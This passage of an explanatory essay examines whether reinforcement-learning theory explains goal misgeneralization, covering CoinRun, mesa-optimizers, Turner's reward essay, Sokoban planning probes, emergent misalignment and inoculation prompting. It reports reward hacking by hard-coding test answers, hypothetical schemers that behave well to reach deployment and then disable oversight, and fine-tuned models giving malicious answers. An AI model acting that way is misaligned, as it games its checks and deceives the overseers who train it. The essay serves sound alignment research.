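So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the dish world, much longer training helped domain randomization a little.

The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent seems to have the most room to improve, and train it on those. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner world, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and with some methods they did so at lower shares. The methods worked as the theory suggests, by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than chance would.

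Their weak point was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward on each level. The experimenters estimated regret as the agent's best result so far on the level minus its current average. In the world of keys and chests, an agent rarely does well on a distinguishing level by luck, so this estimate could miss the agent's real shortfall. ACCEL did worse there than domain randomization. When the experimenters supplied the true best reward, calculated by a separate program, ACCEL generalized well in all three worlds, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

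When there were no distinguishing levels to find, the only method that could still prevent the failure was a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' methods therefore don't require knowing the proxy in advance, but they need some way to reach situations where it fails. They also assume the reward is reliable in those situations.

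### Is this ordinary generalization?

Pope divided bad behaviour into what training had directly rewarded and "literally anything else". The CoinRun agent's bad behaviour came from a spurious correlation, which puts it in the second group, so the experiment doesn't contradict what he said about ice cream. He also wrote that most misalignment scenarios worth much thought involve an AI that behaves well in training and badly in deployment.

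But CoinRun makes Pope's division harder to use. Training rewarded the agent's behaviour thousands of times if we describe it as running to the right-hand end, but the behaviour never occurred in training if we describe it as running past a coin. To predict more of whatever earned reward, as Pope does, we first have to decide what counts as the same action. We can't decide this from the training log, because both descriptions fit it.

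One response is that all machine learning generalizes this way. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the problem as "a specific form of robustness failure for learning algorithms" and treats it as one of several ways a learned program can fail in new conditions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention image classifiers that label a skin lesion malignant because the photo includes a ruler. These classifiers learn from labelled pictures rather than rewards, yet they make much the same mistake. If the problem is an ordinary failure of generalization, the usual remedies should work, and the experiments show that they often do. Varying the coin's position and using regret-based training both reduced the failure, and both methods stay within RL and keep gradient descent.

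*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for caution about the usual remedies. If a system plans using learned models of how the world works and what is rewarding, a better model of the world will help it avoid blunders. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement will help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. So besides improving performance in new situations, a remedy has to include situations where the competing goals call for different actions, as they did when the coins were moved.

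The other response, that inductive bias is the main explanation and isn't an RL concept, is only partly right. The concept does come from outside RL, and the experiments with random seeds are good evidence that reward, policy and training procedure together don't always determine which goal a system learns. But some of the bias arises within RL. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic learned different proxies from the same reward, a split that can't occur in a system without a critic. RL also covers the advantage of a proxy that gives more frequent feedback, since the field has long dealt with rare rewards.

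Whether Pope's claim holds depends partly on how much "the standard language of reinforcement learning" includes. Reward, policy and regret are enough to identify when a wrong goal is possible, and sometimes to prevent it, but not to predict which goal a system will learn. If the standard language also includes what RL researchers borrow from the rest of machine learning, it has a term for what determines that goal, but the term explains little by itself. Saying that an agent chose colour because it was biased towards colour only repeats the observation. The account based on red and green pictures is better because it led to a new test, which it mostly passed.

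The hardest cases for the optimistic response are those in which nobody can supply the correct reward. Friedl and colleagues imagine training a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all her labels are right, the system may learn to report what she would say rather than whether the code is correct. These two goals differ only on bugs too subtle for her to notice. In CoinRun, the designer could separate the intended goal from the proxy by moving the coin, but here the examples that would separate them are the ones the engineer would label wrongly. Without those examples, the system may learn to imitate her. Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable system will learn to imitate her if she includes them and her mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

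## Does explaining these failures need a concept of goals inside the network?

Saying that the CoinRun agent had the goal of reaching the right-hand end describes its behaviour from outside. The network might contain a procedure that compares possible routes and picks the one that ends furthest to the right, or it might only contain a rule like "run right, and jump if something is in the way". Both would earn the same reward in training. They would behave differently on a level where the route to the end begins with a long detour to the left, because only the procedure that compares routes could find that route. RL usually describes a system by its policy and its reward, and leaves open how the network computes the policy. Some researchers think RL needs an extra concept to describe that computation.

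### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known proposal. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

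If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the score that training uses to adjust the network, and programmers either write it or train a model to supply it. The learned objective is the score that the network uses to choose between its options, and it is whatever gradient descent happened to find that did well in training.

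Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems: outer alignment, which is getting the base objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment, which is getting the learned objective to match the base objective. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. If the agent searches for routes to red things, it will ignore a blue door, even though the base objective was right.

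Why would training produce a search at all? For noughts and crosses it probably wouldn't, since a few fixed rules give perfect play. Chess has too many positions for that, and the best programs of 2019 looked ahead. Hubinger and colleagues capture the difference in a toy model:

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training can use f(x) of these bits to build a network that does x bits of search each time it runs. Training must divide the remaining bits, which go into ready-made behaviour, among N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. The network's own search isn't divided by N, because the network repeats it in each new situation. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x².

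| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Ready-made behaviour per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |

In the model, the network hardly needs to search when there are two kinds of situation, but search accounts for more than three-quarters of the work when there are fifty. The model overstates the need for search because it leaves out any learning that carries over from one kind of situation to another.

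Search is also compact. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, and training methods tend to favour simple solutions. But search takes computing time, so a tight limit on time per decision favours ready-made rules. Gradient descent also has to reach the search procedure through a series of small improvements, and a partly built search procedure may not improve performance.

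Even when the base objective is right, a network that searches may do better in training with a proxy objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To avoid stubbing her toe, she would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain would avoid it without that calculation. The box-opening agents did better with a reward for opening boxes for much the same reason, but here the proxy is inside the learner, so the designer can't read it off the reward function.

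### Are inner failures really outer ones?

One critic argued that most of the inner problem reduces to two other kinds of failure. If bad behaviour after deployment is optimal for the training objective, the objective was wrong, which is an outer failure. If it isn't optimal, training missed a better policy, which is a failure of optimization. This argument applies whether or not the network contains a search. On this view, a learned optimizer adds a problem of its own only if it exploits the imperfections of training, for instance by behaving so that gradient descent leaves its objective unchanged.

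Others replied that this leaves out distribution shift, as when the music app plays a lullaby on the morning run. If the training objective is the average reward over training evenings, the app's policy is optimal, and the critic has to call this an outer failure, even though the reward function would have given that lullaby 0. If the objective is the same reward averaged over every situation in which the app will ever be used, the policy isn't optimal, and the critic has to blame optimization, even though no amount of further training on evenings would have helped.

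Unlimited data doesn't remove the difficulty either. The critic gave the example of a system that diagnoses cancer from scans. A scan doesn't always contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so the same image will sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without. The best guess then depends on how common cancer is. If it is rarer among the patients being diagnosed than in the training data, the system's guesses can be wrong however many scans it has learned from.

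The critic accepted that one could treat distribution shift as a separate part of the problem. A designer then needs three things: a reward function that scores good policies highly in the situations the system will meet, policies that do as well in those situations as in training, and successful optimization. The two sides still disagreed about which part to call "outer", but this division is enough to explain the music app and CoinRun without referring to search. So the critic was right that explaining those cases doesn't require a learned optimizer. But the argument doesn't show that the failures come from bad rewards, which is what "outer" suggests to most readers.

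### Proxies without search

A related objection is that the concept of a learned optimizer is too narrow. An agent that moves towards any key in sight and otherwise follows the wall would behave much like the one that hoarded keys, even though it doesn't rank outcomes by how many keys it ends up with. A small network can compute this rule in a single pass, without comparing plans. Its parameters would contain no objective about keys, because the rule doesn't use one.

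People may not meet the definition either. We usually weigh a handful of options and seldom consult anything like an explicit score, yet we can be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals. Some critics therefore prefer a broader concept, close to goal misgeneralization, under which we judge a system's goal from its behaviour and don't require a search.

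A defender of the narrower concept answered with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob spends 23 hours a day living like Carol and one hour working on his escape. A prison with five layers of security, each failing independently one time in ten, will hold Carol with 99.999 per cent certainty. But Bob, like Alice, will look for a plan that defeats all five layers at once, so his chance of escaping is similar to hers. By the same reasoning, a network that mostly follows rules could still be dangerous if it occasionally searches for ways to reach a wrong goal.

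### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner starts from the training rule instead. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which he says grew out of conversations with Pope, he objects to a standard textbook's definition of RL as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In his view, reward strengthens some ways of thinking and acting and weakens others, so the trained agent won't necessarily seek reward.

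Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen that kind of processing. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to then want to press the button, since its training has never strengthened acting for the sake of the button. If the robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

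The policy-gradient rule fits this account. The reward R multiplies the update to the network, but the network need not receive R as an input. The rule also adjusts the policy only in response to actions the agent took. If an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing its reward button at each step, it has about an 18 per cent chance of ever pressing it in 200 million steps, the length of the CoinRun training. Until it does, no update can reinforce pressing it.

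Some people answer that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, the same ambiguity as in the CoinRun levels.

Turner later narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which isn't true of every method. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn a policy without a built-in model of how the world responds. Other methods can behave differently, such as value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes the value of good situations back to those that lead to them. After enough repetitions, the agent would cross the world to get a hugely rewarding drug. Turner replies that this guarantee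 assumes the agent tries everything, and that an agent doing so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

The strongest objections appeared in the comments. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want the task first, and then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible only if reward and task agree almost everywhere. When people score a system's answers, the reward is nearly always slightly inaccurate, so a system that works out what the scorer will like can gain a little on almost every example. Byrnes pointed out that a small gain may not determine which policy the system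 learns, because other features of the training method can favour a different one.

Turner's case is therefore strongest when seeking reward would require something unusual, such as pressing a button that the agent never touched in training. It is weaker when attending to the score slightly increases reward on ordinary tasks. He said that he had not yet analysed RL starting from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. Evidence about attention to scores has since become available in that setting. He also doubts that people are indifferent to reward. He expects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

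Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimizers, replied that the paper already assumed that reward works only by reinforcing what the network computes. Turner thought the paper obscured this by calling reward an "objective". Either way, Turner's argument uses RL's own update rule to reject a common RL description of agents as reward maximizers. This supports Pope, since seeing that an agent may not want its reward requires no new paradigm. But to say what the agent wants instead, Turner has to guess which thoughts the updates strengthened, and he says he isn't certain that ordinary English can describe them.

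### Several motives, one record of reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) can be used to list the candidates, which it calls "cognitive patterns". These are pieces of a network's processing that influence what it does. Training keeps or discards patterns according to the behaviour they cause, so the relevant ones are those whose effects on behaviour in training would get them into the deployed system. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern.

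| Pattern | What it aims for | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | Finds new ways to score well or keep its influence |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal, for which it first has to get through training | Seeks power, for example by disabling oversight |
| Kludge | A bundle of proxies that suited the training tasks | Keeps pursuing the same proxies, and probably won't find radically new strategies |

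Suppose a coding assistant can pass its tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. If training rewards this most, an ideal fitness-seeker will do it for the score, an ideal schemer to reach deployment, and an ideal kludge because passing tests is one of the things it pursues. All three earn the same reward, so we can't tell from their reward records which one training has produced. We would need to know this to predict what happens when the assistant gains access to the computer that runs the tests.

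This account describes possibilities and doesn't show that any particular system contains a schemer. The three patterns behave identically only if each finds the best available behaviour and there is just one such behaviour. Real systems fall short of that, and their mistakes might reveal which pattern is present. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. It predicts that AIs will also acquire some motives after training, through something like human cultural evolution, once they are stable enough over long periods to influence one another.

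### Looking for plans in a puzzle-solver

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were speculating about future systems. Since then, researchers have looked inside trained networks for signs of planning, most thoroughly in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

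The agents use a network called a DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stores a grid of numbers that lines up with the squares of the puzzle, carries it over from one move to the next, and typically updates it three times before each move. Its training is model-free, so nobody gives it a planning procedure or tells it how boxes move. Yet it solves more puzzles when given extra time at the start, as we would expect if it were planning.

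Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's internal activity using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from that activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the puzzle itself, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the predictions. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

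They then held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles. As the network continued to compute, the routes it represented became better predictions of the agent's later actions. In some puzzles, the network seemed to form an obvious route, detect that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles for redirecting the agent and 200 for redirecting a box, with each set made up of 25 designs in eight orientations. Every puzzle had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by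 the long route.

| What they redirected | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The agent's plans evidently influence what it does, although the control over boxes was far from complete. The plans became readable during training at about the same time as the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mostly from inspecting examples.

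In parallel work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) found a plan inside a similar agent's network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. An observer who saw only the pacing might have attributed it to confusion.

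Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square, and 59 of them store parts of planned paths. A high number in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. The network's connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

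To test this account, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. They then used their understanding of the agent's method to improve it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 puzzles, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle when they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

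Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers exist and that this agent is one. The agent does seem to search, and the numbers in its path channels work somewhat like the values RL assigns to actions. They are less like an explicitly represented objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't include this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter path because a shorter path connects to its target sooner and then suppresses the other path. The experimenters exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent's internal standard therefore differs from its reward, but harmlessly, since the agent still planned towards the intended targets. This makes it good evidence that model-free training can produce search, but not that it produces search for the wrong thing.

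They found the same main features in four other networks they had trained. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually convenient for finding planning because the network's numbers line up with the board.

### Knowing the better action without taking it

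Language models have no such layout, and a probe can mislead in any network. In a famous experiment, researchers used probes to recover the board from a network trained on Othello moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against a similar problem when it looks for plans. Its probe has to predict a whole route at once, because a probe that predicts one move at a time could use its earlier predictions to construct a sensible route that the model never represented.

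Language models show some evidence of planning over short distances. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model represented how a line of text would end and used this to shape the words leading up to that ending. Planning a single line is very different from having a lasting goal.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested whether a language model's estimate of which action is better determines what it does. They tested three models in a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles and in a simulated shop, and trained probes to read the models' estimates of the relative value of the available actions. In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe identified a worse one in less than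 2 per cent. In the shop, the probe identified the best action while the model chose a worse one about 40 to 44 per cent of the time.

The probe might have calculated some of these values from the model's record of the grid. Luo and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the probe also worked where the agent had to go around a known obstacle and distance to the goal was misleading. But pushing the models' activity in the direction that the probe used had a limited and inconsistent effect on their choices. Luo and colleagues found a direction that worked better by measuring how the activity naturally changed when the values of the actions changed. Pushing the activity in that direction raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

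Finding a representation of value in a network isn't enough to show that the network pursues it. Interventions like those in Sokoban are essential because a goal that doesn't influence action can't explain a failure.

### Which failures need an inner goal?

The forager's switch to ice cream can be explained without a concept of goals inside the network. Ice cream was available and gave more reward, so a learner that simply repeats what was rewarded would make the same switch. The CoinRun failure and the hoarded keys don't require the concept either, because the ambiguity of the training levels and the network's inductive bias explain them. In these cases, "goal" is a convenient summary of the agent's behavior, which a set of fixed rules could account for.

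The concept of an inner goal becomes useful when a system reaches its proxy by means that training never rewarded. Suppose an update gives the music app control of the volume. If the app has only learned a rule for choosing quiet songs, it will leave the volume alone. If its network searches for ways to make the music quiet, it may play a loud song and turn it down. Training never rewarded that action, so we wouldn't predict it by assuming that the app repeats what was rewarded. We could predict it if we knew what the network was searching for and what it had learned about the volume control.

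Some failures also depend on what a system believes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly thinks that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, then stops, although neither its reward function nor its goal has changed. A list of rewarded habits would not explain why better knowledge makes the robot worse at its job.

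These explanations still use existing RL ideas, since planning with a model of the world and a measure of value is standard in the field. The new claim is that a network can acquire both when nobody built them in. The schemer is harder to fit into RL's usual framework. It behaves well in training because it expects this to get it deployed, so its model of the world has to include the training process that is shaping it. In the policy-gradient rule, that process acts on the policy from outside. The rule can describe how the schemer's good behaviour earned reward, but it can't explain why the behaviour stops once the schemer no longer needs it to get deployed.

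## Does the reward decide what a language model comes to pursue?

A coding assistant might pass its tests for any of several reasons and have the same reward record in each case. To test how far the reward determines what a language model comes to pursue, researchers can keep the answers in the training data fixed and change only the request that comes before them. In several experiments, changing the request has made a large difference, which suggests that what a model comes to pursue doesn't depend only on which answers training strengthens.

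### The same insecure code, asked for differently

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned finished chat models, which means they trained them further on a small set of new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

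The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

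They also ran two controls. In one, the same requests received secure answers. In the other, the insecure answers stayed the same, but the users asked for them openly and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour on the standard questions.

The result bears on RL even though the experiment used no reward function. Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of each answer in the set, as the policy-gradient rule would if every answer had the same positive value of R − b. In those terms, both groups of models received the same reward for the same acts, but only one group turned nasty.

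Later tests weaken the contrast. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 seven times on the version with legitimate requests. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when each question came in a note from a teacher who was preparing a class and wanted the answer for legitimate purposes only, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles in this way, answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code had misalignment rates close to zero with or without the note. So the legitimate requests had confined much of GPT-4.1's bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data, without eliminating it. In the same test, only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

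Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models fine-tuned on the educational version. Nadaf did find a difference in the first step of training. For 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, the first update on insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the first update on the same code with an educational request. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push the two updates shared, and an update on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than either of them. The evidence that the request determines how far misbehaviour spreads therefore comes mostly from larger models.

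### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread in November 2025, this time with real rewards. They studied the RL that Anthropic uses to produce its models, in which automatic checks score the model's work on coding tasks. A model that learned to cheat the checks also began to misbehave more broadly, and it still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* takes recent evidence to suggest that reward hacking generalises readily, though MacDiarmid and colleagues' result comes from one company's production system.

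They also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the prompt says during training that cheating is allowed, and developers remove that sentence afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the misalignment. A designer who considered only the reward would have no reason to expect this, because permission to cheat doesn't reduce the reward for cheating.

Two groups studied the method in simpler settings in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead told it during training that it always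 used capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish but hardly used capitals.

They then studied emergent misalignment with three sets of training data: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and a set in which the assistant merely had odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the misalignment in each case, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code without being told to.

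Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flawed training data. For each, they measured how strongly different prompts brought out the bad behaviour before training and compared this with how well the same prompts protected against it.

| What the training answers did | What the added prompt did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer | Asked for code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
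| Scored restaurant reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance | Said that such reviews score higher | 0.90 |
| Agreed with users, who happened always to be right | Said that the user was right | 0.57 |
| Argued persuasively but rudely | Asked for a rude reply | 0.69 |

The prompts that most strongly brought out a behaviour before training were usually the ones that best prevented the model from learning it. In the coding experiment, Qwen-2-7B wrote more correct solutions after training than before with two of the four inoculation prompts, even though every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write proper Python.

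The method is sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond as if" it was correct worked much less well. The method also requires knowing which bad behaviour to name in the prompt. In preliminary tests, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. One model, Qwen 2.5, became more likely to cheat when asked to.

### A cheat trained on honest answers

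Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner used the same technique in reverse. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, they gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing code that recognised the particular input and returned the wrong answer the test required. With a system prompt urging it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time.

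The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones, which they checked by hand and with another model. This left 146 examples. They then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more than before. When they left the encouragement in during training, the rate of cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

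The written reasoning that came with the answers explains much of this. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In some examples, it considered building in a special case, decided against it, and wrote correct code. The filter checked only the code, but training raised the probability of every word, including the words about getting round the tests. Because nothing in the prompt encouraged those words, the model became more inclined to think about cheating unprompted.

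Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, saw this as support for his view that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. A commenter separated two versions of that claim. Training clearly makes a model more likely to write the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer. It is less clear that training strengthens the hidden computation that produced those words, since gradient descent will make whichever change most easily raises their probability. The experiment supports the first version but mostly doesn't test the second.

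Other commenters were less surprised. One pointed out that engineers already train models on answers written under a helpful prompt so that the models behave as if the prompt were there, and that traces of a bad prompt might well survive filtering. Another suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The effect is also limited, since training on the same honest answers made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheat less. Every model still cheated more than it did when the original prompt stayed in.

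Azarbal and colleagues use "recontextualization" as the general term for generating answers under one prompt and then training the model on them under another. Switching from a prompt that encourages cheating to an innocent one teaches the model to cheat. The reverse switch is a form of inoculation, and Tan and colleagues cite separate work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced reward gaming in RL.

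### Is the prompt just part of the situation?

This suggests an argument against Pope. If rewarding the same acts can make one model helpful and another malicious, the reward alone doesn't explain what a model comes to pursue.

The natural reply is that RL theory does not imply that reward alone decides what a model comes to pursue. The policy-gradient rule adjusts the probability of an action *in a situation*, and for a language model the prompt is the situation. Writing insecure code for a teacher and slipping it into a customer's program are the same act in different situations. The rule therefore predicts that learners rewarded in different situations will behave differently.

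This reply can be made more exact. Suppose a model cheats with probability p, and a score z determines p through the same S-shaped curve that set the music app's choice of song. When the model earns reward for cheating, the rule raises z in proportion to the slope of log p, which is

slope of log p = 1 − p

If the model has a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the slope is 0.95. If permission in the prompt has already raised that chance to 90 per cent, the slope is 0.1. The same act with the same reward therefore changes the model nine and a half times as much without permission. Tan and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for inoculation, in which the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change.

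To see what happens when the prompt goes away, let z have two parts:

z = g + (c + k, if a certain sentence is in the prompt)

Here g is a tendency to cheat that applies everywhere, c is a learned response to the sentence, and the constant k is the effect the sentence had before training because of its meaning. g starts at −3 and c at 0, and training continues until the model cheats 95 per cent of the time on the training prompts. k is 5 if the sentence gives permission to cheat and 0 if it is irrelevant.

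| Sentence in the training prompts | Cheating at the start of training | Cheating afterwards, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| Irrelevant | 5% | 49% |
| Permission to cheat | 88% | 7% |

If the model trains without an added sentence, all the learning goes into g. If it trains with a sentence permitting it to cheat, it needs to learn very little, and half of that learning goes into c, which has no effect once the sentence is removed. But when the sentence is restored, the model cheats 95 per cent of the time.

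Real models behave rather like the bottom row. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against taking on the persona of Hitler, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be him, but nearly always did when given the training prompt again. The pattern also appears without inoculation. The same researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code. Developers are more likely to face this problem than a model trained only on bad code, since any bad examples in their data will usually be mixed with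 many good ones.

Training closer to RL helps somewhat. In RL, a model learns from answers it has produced itself, whereas most of these experiments used answers from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When the model had written the wrong answers itself, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time if the training prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written them. Milder variants of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't reliably help.

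So the reply handles these results well, but it relies on k, which doesn't come from the rewards. In the toy model, k is why permission works much better than an irrelevant sentence. The gap between the two is even wider in the experiments. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt which resembled a working one, but left out any mention of flawed code, did nothing to reduce emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise got much worse results from unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#". If all that mattered were learning to tie the behaviour to some feature of the prompt, these sentences should have worked nearly as well.

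Tan and colleagues also tried to create k themselves. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" in those training prompts protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct mention of Spanish did. "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against the capitals, and nobody has explained why. Wichers and colleagues found an exception in the other direction. Before training, none of their prompts could get Qwen-2-7B to cheat, perhaps because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet the prompts still protected it.

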